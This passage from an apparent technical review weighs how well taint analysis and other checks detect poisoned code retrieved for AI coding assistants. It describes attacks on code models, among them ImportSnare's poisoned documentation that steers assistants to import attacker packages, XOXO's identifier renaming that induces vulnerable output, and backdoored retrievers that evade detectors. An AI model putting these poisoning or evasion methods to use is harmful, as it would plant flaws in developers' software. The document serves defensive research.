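Building the graph after the request arrives takes much more computation, at least with a language model. DyRetriever's exploration took about 41 seconds per function on the CoderEval benchmark with Qwen3-Coder. Removing it from the full system cut token use by about 64% on that benchmark and by about 60% on DevEval. These figures cover only calls between functions, so tracing values through each function would add to them.

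Asking a language model to judge the retrieved material directly has not worked well either. *ImportSnare* (2025) describes an attack that uses poisoned documentation to make an assistant import a package of the attacker's choice. The researchers gave a powerful model the retrieved documents, the complete prompt and the assistant's output, and asked it to look for harmful code or suspicious packages. The detection rate for the documents was low, which they attribute partly to some of the documents not being poisoned. Checking every retrieved document was also costly.

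Even so, some checks have to wait for the request. An agent can open a file that the index doesn't cover and that therefore has no stored verdict. The developer's task is also unknown until the request arrives, so a stored verdict can't reflect whether the task calls for what the code does.

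## How well does taint analysis detect malicious code in public packages?

Several teams have tested taint analysis on packages, the bundles of code that developers publish for others to install, but nobody appears to have tested it on code retrieved for an AI assistant. Almost anyone can publish a package on npm or PyPI, its Python counterpart. Like the curator of a knowledge base, the people who run these registries must judge strangers' code without knowing what its authors intended.

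In the most relevant test, taint analysis found no flow to examine in 44% of the malicious packages. Among the packages where it did find one, taint analysis and a small language model together caught 73% of the malicious packages and wrongly flagged about 4% of the harmless ones.

### How a package differs from a snippet

A package comes with a description of its purpose, often earlier versions, and all its own files, so an analyser can follow data from one file to the next. A retrieved snippet may be a single function with none of this.

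A malicious package can also do harm sooner than a poisoned snippet. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* that npm runs a package's installation scripts automatically and with the user's full privileges. A poisoned snippet does harm only after the model imitates it and somebody runs the result.

Malicious packages also usually do a different kind of harm from the code used in poisoning studies. Nguyen and colleagues describe the 2025 Shai-Hulud attack on npm, in which malicious packages stole secrets, published further compromised packages and spread across thousands of repositories. Stealing a secret involves a flow from a source to a sink, so taint analysis is a natural way to look for it, although Nguyen and colleagues don't report testing it on Shai-Hulud. The main poisoning studies used vulnerable functions instead, such as one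 that opens a file without checking its name.

Package detectors are supposed to let through code that is vulnerable but not malicious. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect npm Malicious Packages*, Zahan, Burckhardt and colleagues (2024) counted it as an error when a model labelled a security vulnerability as malware, which happened with 22 packages. Good results on packages are therefore evidence about how well a detector catches malicious snippets, but provide little evidence about vulnerable ones.

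### The npm slicing study

In December 2025, Nguyen and colleagues posted *Taint-Based Code Slicing for LLMs-based Malicious NPM Package Detection*, which they later revised and renamed. Their method cuts each package down to slices, the statements along flows between listed sensitive operations, and a language model scores each slice. The median slice has 228 tokens, while the median package has 3,594.

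DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, a small open-weight model, gives each slice four scores between 0 and 1, for malware, security risk, disguised code and the model's own confidence. Only the malware score affects the verdict, and a single slice scoring 0.8 or higher flags the whole package. This helps catch an attack hidden in a large package, but it also gives large harmless packages more chances to cause a false alarm. If each harmless slice had a 1% chance of a high score, independently of the others, a harmless package with 20 slices would have an 18% chance of being flagged.

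The team compared taint slices with two other ways of presenting the same packages to the model. Plain splitting cuts the full code into 500-token pieces. Control-flow slicing starts at a sink and collects the statements that could run before it. It requires those statements to include a source, but doesn't check whether any data passes from the source to the sink. The last column of the table is derived from the published precision and recall.

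| Input to the model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Harmless packages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain splitting | 75.41% | 87.05% | 55.52% | 11% |
| Control-flow slices | 75.65% | 95.98% | 60.49% | 3% |
| Taint slices | 87.04% | 96.23% | 72.90% | 4% |

Two of the accuracy figures in the table are inconsistent with its precision and recall figures. With 1,453 malicious and 1,084 harmless packages, the precision and recall imply an accuracy of about 83% for taint slices and about 70% for plain splitting. Taint slices are still more accurate than control-flow slices, but by 7 points rather than 11. All of that difference comes from detecting more malicious packages, since the two kinds of slice caused about the same number of false alarms.

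The threshold of 0.8 matters a great deal. At 0.7, precision fell to 64%. Lowering a threshold can't reduce the number of malicious packages caught, so at least 54% of the harmless packages must have been flagged at 0.7, compared with 4% at 0.8. This is hard to reconcile with the team's statement that harmless slices cluster near 0.1 and few cases fall in between. Anyone using a different model would have to find a new threshold.

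### Packages that produced no slice

The results cover 2,537 of the original 7,309 packages. Removing broken or empty archives left 5,973, and removing packages that had no code or used none of the listed operations left 5,842. The second step removed no harmless packages, so all 3,242 remaining harmless packages used at least one listed operation. The list includes `JSON.stringify`, which turns data into text and is common in ordinary JavaScript.

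Joern then found at least one flow in 56% of the malicious packages and 33% of the harmless ones. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the empty results mainly to disguised code and to programs that construct code or choose functions while running. They also mention the three-minute time limit and JavaScript's asynchronous functions. These functions run later, for example when a download finishes, which can break the link between a source and a sink. They don't say how many packages each cause accounts for. Many harmless packages may have had no flow to find.

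A working filter would need a rule for these packages. The table below applies the study's error rates to all 5,842 packages that used a listed operation.

| Rule for packages with no slice | Malicious packages stopped | Harmless packages stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Let them through | 41% | 1% |
| Block them | 85% | 68% |

Neither rule is attractive. Nguyen and colleagues recommend analyzing such packages another way, such as by running them in a sandbox (an isolated environment), but did not test that combination.

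The packages with no slice also make it harder to compare taint slicing with plain splitting, which can pass any package to the model. The team tested plain splitting only on the 2,537 packages that had a slice. If it worked equally well on the rest, it would catch 56% of all the malicious packages, compared with 41% for taint slicing, but with many more false alarms.

### Results from other detectors

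Nguyen and colleagues adapted their npm method from OCS-BERT, an earlier system for PyPI. Both systems use taint analysis to extract sensitive slices of code. OCS-BERT passes the slices to a classifier trained on examples, while the npm system scores them with a general code model. According to Nguyen and colleagues, slicing made detection on PyPI considerably more precise and efficient. The two systems handle different languages and packages, so their results aren't directly comparable.

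*MalGuard* (2025), another PyPI detector, analyzes only calls. It builds a call graph for each known malicious package and measures how central each operation is to get features for a simple classifier. It found 113 previously unknown malicious packages among 64,348 new uploads.

Guo and colleagues ran the broadest recent comparison, testing 11 npm detectors on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless packages. GuardDog, a free tool that uses Semgrep's taint rules, had the highest F1 score of the conventional tools, at 93.3%. It may have had some advantage, because the experts who confirmed which packages were malicious used GuardDog and one other tool to find the code to examine.

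GuardDog's rules matched something in 90% of the malicious packages, so the 44% gap in the slicing study probably isn't a fixed limit of taint analysis. Guo and colleagues found that 80% of the malware used no evasion techniques. If the same is true of Nguyen and colleagues' packages, disguised code can't explain most of their empty slices, and a better slicer or a longer time limit might fill some of them.

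Guo and colleagues describe a harder problem, which they call the gap between capability and intent. The same operation can run a build script or give an attacker control of the machine, and the line of code that calls it may look identical in both cases. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026), by several of the same researchers, puts the false-alarm rates of existing PyPI tools at 15% to 30% and attributes them to this gap.

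IntelGuard, the most accurate detector in the npm comparison, had an F1 score of 96.0%. It retrieves descriptions of known malware from a collection built from over 8,000 threat reports, then uses a language model to judge whether the code's behaviour fits the package's stated purpose. Guo and colleagues also rebuilt SocketAI, a detector by Zahan and colleagues that uses a model to judge the code without retrieved descriptions. With the same model as IntelGuard, SocketAI's recall was 49 points lower, so at most 51%.

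SocketAI had done far better in its developers' test on 5,115 mostly small npm packages. With GPT-4, it missed 90 of about 2,180 malicious packages and raised 3 false alarms. With GPT-3.5, it missed 52 and raised 195 false alarms. CodeQL, running 39 rules written for malicious packages, missed 60 and falsely flagged 684, or 23% of the harmless packages. Its low number of misses slightly overstates how well it detects malicious packages, because the rules' developers had worked from the same past attacks.

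Those models are now old, but the test also supports using static analysis to choose which files a model reads. CodeQL flagged 4,146 of the 18,754 files. Having GPT-4 read just those files would have cut its cost from $2,014 to $482, but GPT-4 would have missed any malicious package in which CodeQL flagged nothing.

*An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on single files from short packages, which are closer in size to a retrieved snippet. The models rarely missed malicious code, but in 51% of the combinations of model, prompt and settings, more than half of the alarms were false. GPT-4.1 made almost no mistakes. The test set had only 10 malicious and 93 harmless files, so one extra error could change a score noticeably.

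In a larger test on 370 malicious packages, the same models had trouble identifying what made each one malicious. They missed many signs that depend on information outside the code, such as whether a package's name imitates a popular package's name. A snippet would usually come with even less of that information.

### Comparing a new version with the old one

Attackers often put malicious code into an update of a trusted package. A detector can then examine what the update adds, which is easier than determining whether the whole package is malicious.

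Sofaer, David and colleagues (2024), in *RogueOne*, do this with data flow. Their system tracks how data moves between objects in a JavaScript package and skips code that the update leaves unchanged. It sorts the objects by origin, into those from the package itself, from another package it depends on, or from the surrounding system. It then compares the flows between these groups before and after the update. In simplified form, the flows to examine are

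*N* = *F*<sub>new</sub> − *F*<sub>old</sub>

where *F*<sub>old</sub> and *F*<sub>new</sub> are the sets of flows in the two versions. Take the photograph tool that secretly sends the user's address book to a stranger. If its first version only read and wrote pictures, *N* contains the flow from the address book to the network. A backup program that has always sent files over the network produces no such difference, so the comparison avoids a false alarm that a plain list of sources and sinks would cause. But a package that was malicious from its first version has no safe predecessor, and an honest new feature can add flows too.

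*Differential Static Analysis for Detecting Malicious Updates to Open Source Packages* (Froh, Gobbi and Kinder, 2023) takes a similar approach with CodeQL. Zahan and colleagues later ran its rules on whole packages, so the 684 false alarms in that test don't show how the rules perform when applied only to what has changed.

Language models can also compare package versions using only the text of the code. Wyss, Tassio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Detection of Malicious Package Updates in npm*, removed unchanged and repeated code from each update, which made the input 95.4% smaller on average than the whole package. Their best model flagged all 209 malicious samples and 8 of 2,000 ordinary updates (0.4%). They put RogueOne's false-alarm rate at 4.7% to 5.2%.

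The perfect detection rate is less impressive than it looks because only 46 of the 209 samples were real malicious updates. The other 163 were altered copies of well-known packages, and all used the same general type of attack.

### How many false alarms can a registry accept?

npm receives about 15 updates a minute, according to an estimate that Wyss and colleagues cite, or 21,600 a day. At their best model's rate of 0.4%, reviewers would have to deal with about 86 false alarms a day. At RogueOne's rate they would have more than 1,000.

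PyPI administrators have said in interviews that even a false-alarm rate of 0.01% would be unacceptably high. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports a trial of a detector set to 0.1%, ten times that rate, on 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days. It found an average of 2.48 malicious packages a day and raised 2 false alarms a day, which seems manageable. The npm slicing method would have raised about 32 false alarms a day on the same number of packages, even if it let through every package with no slice.

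The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on how much code there is to check and what happens after an alarm. In the same project, a large company accepted a rate of 10% because it was monitoring only 1,596 packages, which led to 1.24 false alarms a day. An assistant that drops flagged snippets needs no human reviewer, but it may lose useful examples. If a filter wrongly flagged 4% of harmless snippets, with independent errors, and each request retrieved ten harmless snippets, about a third of requests would lose at least one.

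### What carries over to retrieved code

Lists of sensitive operations are the easiest part to reuse, because an analyser can look for the same names in a snippet. However, a file can import an operation under another name, so the analyser needs the import statements to find it reliably, and a snippet may omit them. The npm list is also designed for detecting malicious programs, so it would be little help in finding a missing check on a file name supplied by a visitor.

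Slices save much less reading when the code is already short. The median taint slice in the npm study had 18 lines, and RepoCoder's snippets for completing single lines had 20. Slicing would help more if it were applied to whole files or projects before indexing splits them into passages. A taint slice also requires the code to contain both the source and the sink of a flow. Nguyen and colleagues found no flow in 44% of the malicious packages, even though they had the complete packages. Analysis of a single function would also miss flows whose source is in a missing caller.

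Comparing versions requires a trustworthy earlier copy. Version control supplies earlier copies when the snippet comes from the project being edited. An external collection may hold only the latest version of each function, and the 85 poisoned functions that Gadey and colleagues added to their collection were new entries with no earlier versions. Even with a trustworthy earlier copy, comparing data flows could miss a deleted safety check, because the same data reaches the same operation in both versions.

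## Which poisoned code does taint analysis miss?

Taint analysis misses poisoned code for two reasons. Some harmful code has no flow from a listed source to a listed sink, so the analyser has nothing to find. Other code has such a flow, but the analyser fails to trace it, for instance because part of the program is missing.

More precise analysis can fix only the lost flows. An analyser given the whole program and an accurate model of every library function would find them. It would still report nothing about a function that shows any customer any other customer's invoice, because no data reaches an operation on the analyser's list in an unsafe form.

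| Problem in the retrieved code | Listed flow? | What the analyser lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Missing permission check | No | The application's rules about who may do what |
| Weakened security setting | No | A rule about that setting |
| Hidden condition that grants access | No | Knowledge of which conditions the owner wanted |
| Misleading comment or name | No | Any change in what the program does |
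| Name of a harmful package | No | The package's code, or a list of trusted packages |
| Function chosen while the program runs | Possibly | The identity of the function |
| Missing caller or imported file | Possibly | The rest of the program |
| Library function without an accurate model | Possibly | The model |

### Missing permission checks

Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026), in *ABSENTIA*, illustrate the problem with an invoicing program. In simplified form, one of its functions is:

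```
@login_required
def get_invoice(invoice_id):
    return find_invoice(id=invoice_id)
```

The first line ensures that the user has logged in. The function then returns the requested invoice without checking whose it is, so any customer can read other customers' invoices by changing the invoice number. The invoice number reaches the database, but it can only select an invoice, not alter the database command, so a taint rule for SQL injection correctly accepts the code.

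Duarte and colleagues write the missing rule as permitted(*u*, *r*), meaning that user *u* may act on resource *r*. Taint analysis can follow *r* from the request to the database, but it has no information about which pairs the application permits. The same function would be correct in a company where all staff share the invoices. CodeQL and Semgrep have rules that look for missing guards, but this function has a guard, the login check on the first line, which is too weak.

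The team tested both tools on 30 published access-control flaws in 25 real web applications. Neither tool found any of the 30, although Semgrep produced 6,398 warnings on the same code. ABSENTIA found 19. It has a language model work out what each entry point to the application should guarantee and then look for a request that breaks the guarantee. In two of the 19 cases, it also reported the flaw after the developers had fixed it. The same model found only three flaws when the team just asked it to audit each application.

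These flaws were accidental, but a poisoned function could omit the same kind of check. ABSENTIA's approach would be hard to apply to a single retrieved function because the missing check could be anywhere in the application, and the applications in the test had a median of 151,000 lines.

Developers can also write the rules themselves. *Anota* (2025) lets them specify in annotations who may do what, and checks those rules while the program runs. Combined with a tool that generates test inputs, it found 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities. For retrieved code, the developer receiving it would have to write the annotations, since an attacker could supply false ones.

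### Weak settings and hidden conditions

Duarte and colleagues also tested CodeQL and Semgrep on the OWASP Benchmark, a collection of artificial programs, some vulnerable and some safe. They left out weak random numbers, insecure cookie settings and broken hashing because a search from source to sink isn't designed to find them. An insecure cookie setting, for example, may be just the fixed value `secure=False`, which involves no data from outside the program. A search for that text would find it, so this is a limit of taint analysis, not of static analysis.

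Missing protections are harder to search for. Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*, give the example of a program that hashes passwords without a salt, a random value that makes identical passwords produce different results. The program still passes its ordinary tests. In their collection of AI-written programs, static analysers gave a warning of the right type for 15% of the programs that worked but were insecure and for about 12% of the secure programs, so a warning was very weak evidence of a flaw.

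Malware often waits for a condition, such as a command from its author, before it does anything harmful. A test run can miss the harm if the condition never becomes true. A static analyser examines both branches, so it can still find a flow that steals a password behind such a condition.

Taint analysis misses poisoned code when the condition is itself the harm, as in the door lock that also opens for a number known only to its programmer. With or without this backdoor, the number that someone types determines whether the door opens. The backdoor only adds one comparison with a fixed value, and taint analysis can't determine whether the owner asked for it.

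### Comments and names that influence the model

A dependence graph leaves out comments because they don't affect what a program does. *CodeCrash* (2025), a test of how well models understand code, added false comments to working programs, such as a claim that the program never fills a certain variable. These comments didn't change the programs' behavior or their dependence graphs.

Taint analysis therefore can't detect misleading comments, though they don't affect its results either. An AI reviewer can detect them but can also be misled by them. Rahman and colleagues remove all comments before their model reviews a program, so that it doesn't mistake a claim of safety for an actual check. This risk may be shrinking, since *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) cites evidence that leading models have become resistant to adversarial comments in code.

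Names in code can influence a model too. In XOXO (March 2025), Štorek and colleagues renamed variables and functions in shared code without changing what the code did. To test the effect, they gave models three solved programming problems as context and asked for a solution to another problem in the same style. They then changed names in the context and counted how often a correct solution became incorrect.

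The attack's average success rate across eight models was 73.20%, but two of the three task sets in that average were ordinary programming tasks that didn't test security. On those, any failed test counted as a success, and the average was 83.67%. On the security tasks, the attack succeeded only if the new solution worked but failed a security test, and the average was 52.26%. GPT 4.1 produced vulnerable code in 50% of these cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 in 40%.

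The attacker in these tests could also query the model repeatedly, and each attack on a security task took an average of about 2,900 to 5,900 queries, depending on the model and the search method. The results therefore describe a persistent attacker with a copy of the victim's set-up, and ordinary renaming would be much less likely to cause a flaw. The security set was also small, and the models solved only 36% to 52% of it without an attack, which left few correct solutions to spoil.

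A filter that uses only dependences can't detect this attack at all. If *s* is a snippet, *s*′ the renamed version and *G* the dependence graph, then

*G*(*s*′) = *G*(*s*)

apart from the labels. The filter must give both versions the same verdict. Blocking the renamed version would mean blocking the harmless original as well. Lists of sources and sinks don't help, because renaming the project's own variables leaves the names of library operations unchanged.

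The flaw appears only in the model's output. In one example, GPT 4.1 wrote a function that should redirect visitors only to addresses within a given domain. With the original context, the function checked that the address either was `example.com` or ended in `.example.com`. With the renamed context, the model left out the dot, so the function would also accept an unrelated site whose name ended in `example.com`. This is the same kind of mistake as the missing slash in CodeQL's picture program, and a taint analyser could easily miss it in the output too.

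Štorek and colleagues argue that static tools struggle with such flaws because the model has left out a defence instead of adding something suspicious. That seems too pessimistic for another of their examples, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 wrote code that puts a user's name into a web page without sanitising it. This is cross-site scripting, a standard target of taint analysis. An analyser that treated the function's input as untrusted could report the flaw in the generated code, though not in the retrieved code.

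A reviewer may not find the renamed code suspicious either. In the team's three detailed examples of vulnerable output, the new names have no obvious connection to the flaw. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) distinguishes between a model that is misled by new names and one that does worse because the code has become unfamiliar. To show that the names mislead a model, researchers have to check whether its answers move in the direction the names suggest. XOXO's success rates measure only whether the answers get worse.

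The tested models are now old, and the team believes GitHub has fixed the specific attack they demonstrated on Copilot. How well renaming works on the leading agents of late 2026 is unknown.

### Harmful packages

The attack in *ImportSnare*, published in September 2025, uses poisoned documentation to make an assistant import the attacker's package instead of a well-known one. The attacker has no direct access to the retriever or the model and doesn't know users' exact requests, but has a collection of similar ones.

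The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the package appeared in an import statement in the output. They tried 21 pairs of real and substitute packages in Python, Rust and JavaScript. On six large models, the success rate ranged from 0% to 96%, depending on the package and model. For GPT-4o, the simple average over the 21 pairs is 27%. One substitute had "malware" in its name, and the six models still imported it for 20% to 53% of requests. The published rates for that package are all multiples of one fifteenth, so they probably come from only 15 requests.

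In a test with one package, the attack began to succeed more often once poisoned documents made up more than 3% of the documents that mentioned the package, or only 0.01% of the whole knowledge base.

An import statement contains no flow for a taint analyser to follow. The line `import charts` only names a package, and the harmful code is in the package itself. The retrieved item may even be a documentation page with no complete program. An analyser could download the package and examine it with the methods registries use, but the researchers point out that an attacker can publish the package after poisoning the documentation. A check during indexing would then find no package to examine.

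Static tools have missed poisoned output in published tests. In ImportSnare, the results from Bandit and two code-quality checkers did not differ significantly between clean and poisoned output. In *Poison with Style* (2026), a study of poisoned training data, Meta's CodeShield detected nothing in three of four weakness classes.

A list of approved packages would address the problem more directly. ImportSnare objects that such a list would make software depend even more heavily on a few popular packages, which models already tend to favor. It reports that GPT-4o, when asked 100 times to complete a line importing a machine-learning package, chose the same package 98 times. The objection is fair for a public assistant, but a company that already approves its packages would lose little.

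### Flows that the analyser loses

In the remaining cases, harmful data does reach a sink, but the analyser cannot trace it there because of a dynamic call, missing code or a poor library model. Such gaps may explain some of the malicious npm packages in which Nguyen and colleagues found no flow.

The OWASP Benchmark gives an idea of how much the rules and models matter, because it supplies complete programs. For the categories that do involve a flow, Duarte and colleagues scored each tool as

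score = share of vulnerable programs flagged − share of safe programs flagged

A perfect tool scores 1 and random guessing scores 0. CodeQL scored 0.49 on Java but only about 0.18 on Python. The comparison is rough because the two sets of programs cover different categories, but Duarte and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to how well CodeQL's ready-made queries suit each language. IRIS, which uses a language model to list each project's sources and sinks, scored 0.44 on Java and 0.24 on Python. Better lists may therefore recover some of the missed flows.

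A program can also reveal information about a value without copying it. If the four-line program printed "expensive" instead of the price whenever the price was above 100, someone who saw that word would know that the price was above 100, although the price itself never reached `print`. An analyser that follows only data dependences would miss this, because the information passes through the condition.

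*On the Limits of Information Flow Techniques for Malware Analysis and Containment* (Cavallaro, Saxena and Sekar, 2008) explains why such flows matter much more in malicious code. An attacker who writes the program can add as many of them as necessary, whereas in a benign program they usually carry too little information to be a threat and an attacker can't add more.

Following control dependences as well would remedy this, but it would also flag many harmless programs. In the corrected picture program, `open` runs only if the visitor's path passes a test. An analyser that spread taint through conditions would therefore connect the visitor's text to everything after the test, including the `open` call that the test makes safe. Cavallaro and colleagues give a similar example, in which a program downloads data and chooses a file name based on the data's format.

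An analyser could treat everything an untrusted program writes as tainted, but this would be sound and useless. Cavallaro and colleagues conclude that information-flow tracking will be of limited use against malware designed to avoid detection.

*Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* (2007) similarly suggests that static analysis alone may no longer be enough to identify malware. Moser, Kruegel and Kirda disguised malicious programs so that even advanced detectors missed them, and proved that the disguise is hard for any static analyser to defeat.

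Both studies deal mainly with compiled programs, which are harder to analyse than a retrieved snippet because they lack most of the names and type information in source code. An attacker probably also has less freedom to disguise a poisoned snippet, because it must still match the developer's request and be clear enough for a model to copy. These results are therefore a warning about determined attackers, but we can't use them to estimate how much poisoned code a filter would miss.

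### What no analyser can decide

Even with complete code and perfect library models, an analyser couldn't find every flow without false alarms. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that "no nontrivial class is completely recursive". So if some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it does.

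A short argument shows why. Take any program `p` that needs no input and opens no files, and put it inside this function:

```
def q(name):
    p()
    open(name)
```

The function reaches `open` only if `p` finishes. An analyser that could always determine whether `name` reaches `open` could also determine whether any program `p` finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program, so no such analyser can exist.

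In practice, an analyser would assume that `p` finishes and report the flow, which would be right for nearly all ordinary code. Rice's theorem allows for tools that raise some false alarms or sometimes answer "unknown". It also doesn't apply to questions about a program's text, so a tool can always determine whether a snippet contains the word `eval`. The theorem doesn't imply anything about how often a tool will be wrong on real snippets.

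It also doesn't explain most of the failures in this section. Even an impossible analyser that could determine everything about a program's behaviour would pass the renamed code in XOXO, because renaming doesn't change behaviour. It would also pass the invoice function until somebody specified who may read which invoice.

### Can a partial filter still raise an attacker's costs?

Even with these gaps, defenders can argue that a filter is worth having because it makes attacks harder. This argument has some support, since most of the npm malware that Guo and colleagues examined used no evasion techniques. A filter can stop many attackers who don't try to evade detection.

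Suppose that a filter catches a share *r* of poisoned snippets and that the attacker can't predict which ones. To get one snippet through, the attacker needs on average

1 / (1 − *r*)

attempts. With the 73% recall of the npm slicing method on packages that had a slice, that comes to about 3.7 attempts instead of one. But the attacker may well be able to predict the result, because tools such as Semgrep and Joern are free to download. The extra cost would then be the work of writing a snippet that passes, which may be much more or much less than this formula suggests.

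The filter's value also depends on what the attacker would do instead. An outside attacker who switched to renaming, as in XOXO, would need thousands of test queries, a copy of the victim's setup and permission to change the victim's project. A filter that forced attackers to switch would therefore be a real improvement.

Switching to a flaw that has no listed flow from source to sink would be much easier for the attacker. Cross-site request forgery carried over into the output especially often in Lin and colleagues' experiments. It usually consists of a missing check on whether the user meant to send a request, so a search from source to sink isn't a natural way to find it. The coding task does limit the attacker's choice, since one that involves opening files may offer no good opportunity for request forgery.

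### Legitimate code that an analyser can't resolve

Defenders also argue that when an analyser loses a flow at a call it can't resolve, it can record that call, whereas a missing permission check leaves no trace in the results. A filter could treat an unresolved call as a reason for review, so disguising the code would draw attention to it.

The difficulty is that a lot of honest code looks the same to an analyser. The online shop might export its orders like this:

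```
def export(orders, format):
    exporter = load_exporter(format)
    exporter.write(orders)
```

The program loads each exporter from a folder of plug-ins, so the shop can add a new format without changing this function. An analyser that sees only the function can't determine which `write` will run or where the orders will go. Yet the design is sensible, and it is the example an assistant needs when a developer asks for a new export format. A reviewer might have to read every plug-in to be sure the code was safe.

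Web applications have a similar problem because the framework often calls the function that handles a request, so it is normal for that function to have no visible caller in the application's own code. The applications in Duarte and colleagues' test had a median of 220 such entry points and used nine frameworks, often with additions of their own. The team used a language model to work out how each application declared its entry points, but this still missed 3 of the 30 vulnerable ones.

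Other warning signs also appear in harmless code. Livshits and colleagues noted that nearly all large JavaScript programs use `eval`, and Cavallaro and colleagues mention that some legitimate companies disguise their code to protect their intellectual property.

For an external collection of single functions, the argument is weaker still, because the analyser will fail to resolve many of them for innocent reasons. If it couldn't resolve half of Gadey and colleagues' 85 poisoned functions and 10% of the 12,053 safe ones, reviewers would have to examine about 1,250 functions, of which only about one in 30 would be poisoned. The 10% is a guess, and the true share could be much higher.

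The argument works better inside a project, where the analyser has the surrounding code and unresolved calls may be rare. If a new contributor adds the first `eval` to a project that has never used one, asking a colleague to look at it takes little effort. In a project built around plug-ins, the same rule would send routine changes to reviewers every day, who would probably soon stop reading them carefully.

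## How does a dependence filter compare with other checks on retrieved code?

A dependence filter follows data through a snippet. Other checks look at the snippet's wording, its author, or the code the assistant writes, so they can catch some poison a dependence filter misses. Nobody appears to have run them all on the same poisoned collection. Separate tests suggest that they find different kinds of harm and that, in a large collection, those with published error rates would raise far more false alarms than correct ones.

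| Check | What it examines | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence flows | Whether data can go from a source to a sink without a sanitiser | Missing permission checks, misleading names, flows through absent code |
| Unusual tokens | Words and symbols that are improbable in ordinary code | Flaws written in ordinary code |
| Learned representations | Snippets whose embeddings stand apart from the rest | Poison that is very rare or resembles the rest |
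| Language-model review | The apparent meaning of the code | Subtle flaws, and flaws that a false claim covers up |
| Origin and version history | Who wrote the code and what they changed | Harm from a trusted contributor |
| Added security guidance | Nothing, since it only adds advice to the prompt | The poison itself, which stays in the prompt |
| Output scanning | The code the assistant has written | Flaws that match no rule |

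### Unusual tokens and embeddings

Some attacks on code models depend on a trigger, a token that the attacker plants in the code. *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (2025) introduces KillBadCode, a detector that searches for such tokens in training data:

1. It trains a small statistical model on clean code to predict each token from the few before it.
2. It deletes the tokens of each suspect sample one at a time and measures how much more probable the remaining code becomes.
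3. It adds up these gains for each token across the whole dataset and treats the tokens with the highest totals as triggers.
4. It deletes every sample that contains one of them.

KillBadCode found every poisoned sample in four datasets where 1% of the samples were poisoned. The paper reports a highest false-alarm rate of 10.07%, but that is an average over five attacks on one dataset, and the rate for one of those attacks was 23.43%.

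Two older detectors use embeddings. Activation clustering sorts the embeddings into two groups and flags the smaller one, while the spectral signature method flags outliers along the directions in which the embeddings vary most. Both did badly in the same tests. On the dataset for finding defects, for example, activation clustering caught 27% of the poison on average and the spectral signature method caught 26%.

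Li and colleagues tested all three detectors against their backdoored retriever. With only ten planted snippets, they found every attack they tried practically undetectable. They then added poisoned snippets to two older attacks until those attacks reached the top ten about as often as their own attack did, and measured recall again.

| Detector | Recall on the two older attacks | Recall on the new attack |
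|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 61–95% | 55–75% |
| Spectral signatures | 2–15% | 0% |
| KillBadCode | 69–100% | 55–70% |

Li and colleagues conclude that their attack evades all three detectors, but the table alone does not clearly show this. For one of the three target words, activation clustering caught more of the new attack than of either older one. They published no false-alarm rates for this test, which makes recall hard to interpret, because a detector that flagged everything would have a recall of 100%.

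None of the tokens KillBadCode flagged was an actual trigger, and it flagged the same set of tokens in a clean knowledge base. It deleted some poisoned snippets only because they happened to contain ordinary tokens that it always flags. KillBadCode ranks tokens and takes the top few, so it will find "triggers" in any collection. Trials of any filter should therefore include a run on clean data.

Gadey and colleagues' poison has no trigger; it works by matching the task well. A search for odd tokens would probably do little against it, although nobody has reported trying one. By contrast, a dependence filter would miss a trigger hidden in a variable's name, but it might find the vulnerable flow in the same function.

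### Pattern matching and language-model review

Li and colleagues also ran Bandit, a free security checker for Python, on the 100 generated snippets they used to test their language-model judge. Measured against the human reviewers, Bandit had a recall of 21.2% and a specificity of 93.8%, compared with 71.2% and 77.1% for the judge.

These percentages fit a sample of 52 vulnerable and 48 safe snippets. Bandit would have flagged 14 snippets, 11 of them correctly, and the language model would have flagged 48, 37 of them correctly. The model found many more vulnerable snippets, and its flags were correct about as often as Bandit's.

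Bandit is a pattern-based linter. It looks in a program's syntax for constructs known to be risky and doesn't trace data from a source to a sink as CodeQL does, so this was not a test of taint analysis. Bandit's results can also depend on small details. In *EVOMAL* (2026), a study of coding agents that save harmful helper programs for later use, changing one line in each program cut the share that Bandit caught from 85% to 7%.

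A team could combine the two approaches by giving a language model the results of a dependence analysis. Slicing code before a model reviews it helped with npm packages, but passing on an analyser's conclusions carries a risk. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested this on 916 vulnerable C and C++ functions, each paired with its corrected version. Their analyser produced notes on which checks protected each sensitive operation, and they replaced some of the notes with false ones.

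True notes raised accuracy by only 2 percentage points, a gain that could be chance. False assurances that a missing check was present lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 points, because the models accepted them. False warnings that a check was missing did no significant harm, because the models looked for the check and found it.

For a dependence filter, this means "no dangerous flow found" is the more hazardous message to pass on, and the filter would produce it for every kind of poison it can't detect. Liu and Gao reduced the problem by having the model verify each note in a separate step and showing it which notes had failed. That recovered 12 points of accuracy for one model, but the gain for a second was about half as large and not statistically significant.

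### False alarms in a collection of 12,138 functions

These error rates also give an idea of how each check would perform on a whole collection. If π is the share of poisoned entries, *r* the recall and *s* the specificity, then

precision = *r*π / (*r*π + (1 − *s*)(1 − π))

Gadey and colleagues' knowledge base had 85 poisoned entries and 12,053 good ones, so π is 0.7%. The first two rows below use the error rates that Li and colleagues measured. The third uses results from *A.S.E 2.0*, in which Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran CodeQL and Joern on 145 real vulnerabilities. The tools missed 17% of the vulnerable versions and flagged 13% of the corrected ones.

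| Check | Poisoned entries flagged | Good entries flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 18 of 85 | 747 | about 2% |
| Language model | 61 of 85 | 2,760 | about 2% |
| CodeQL and Joern | 71 of 85 | 1,567 | about 4% |

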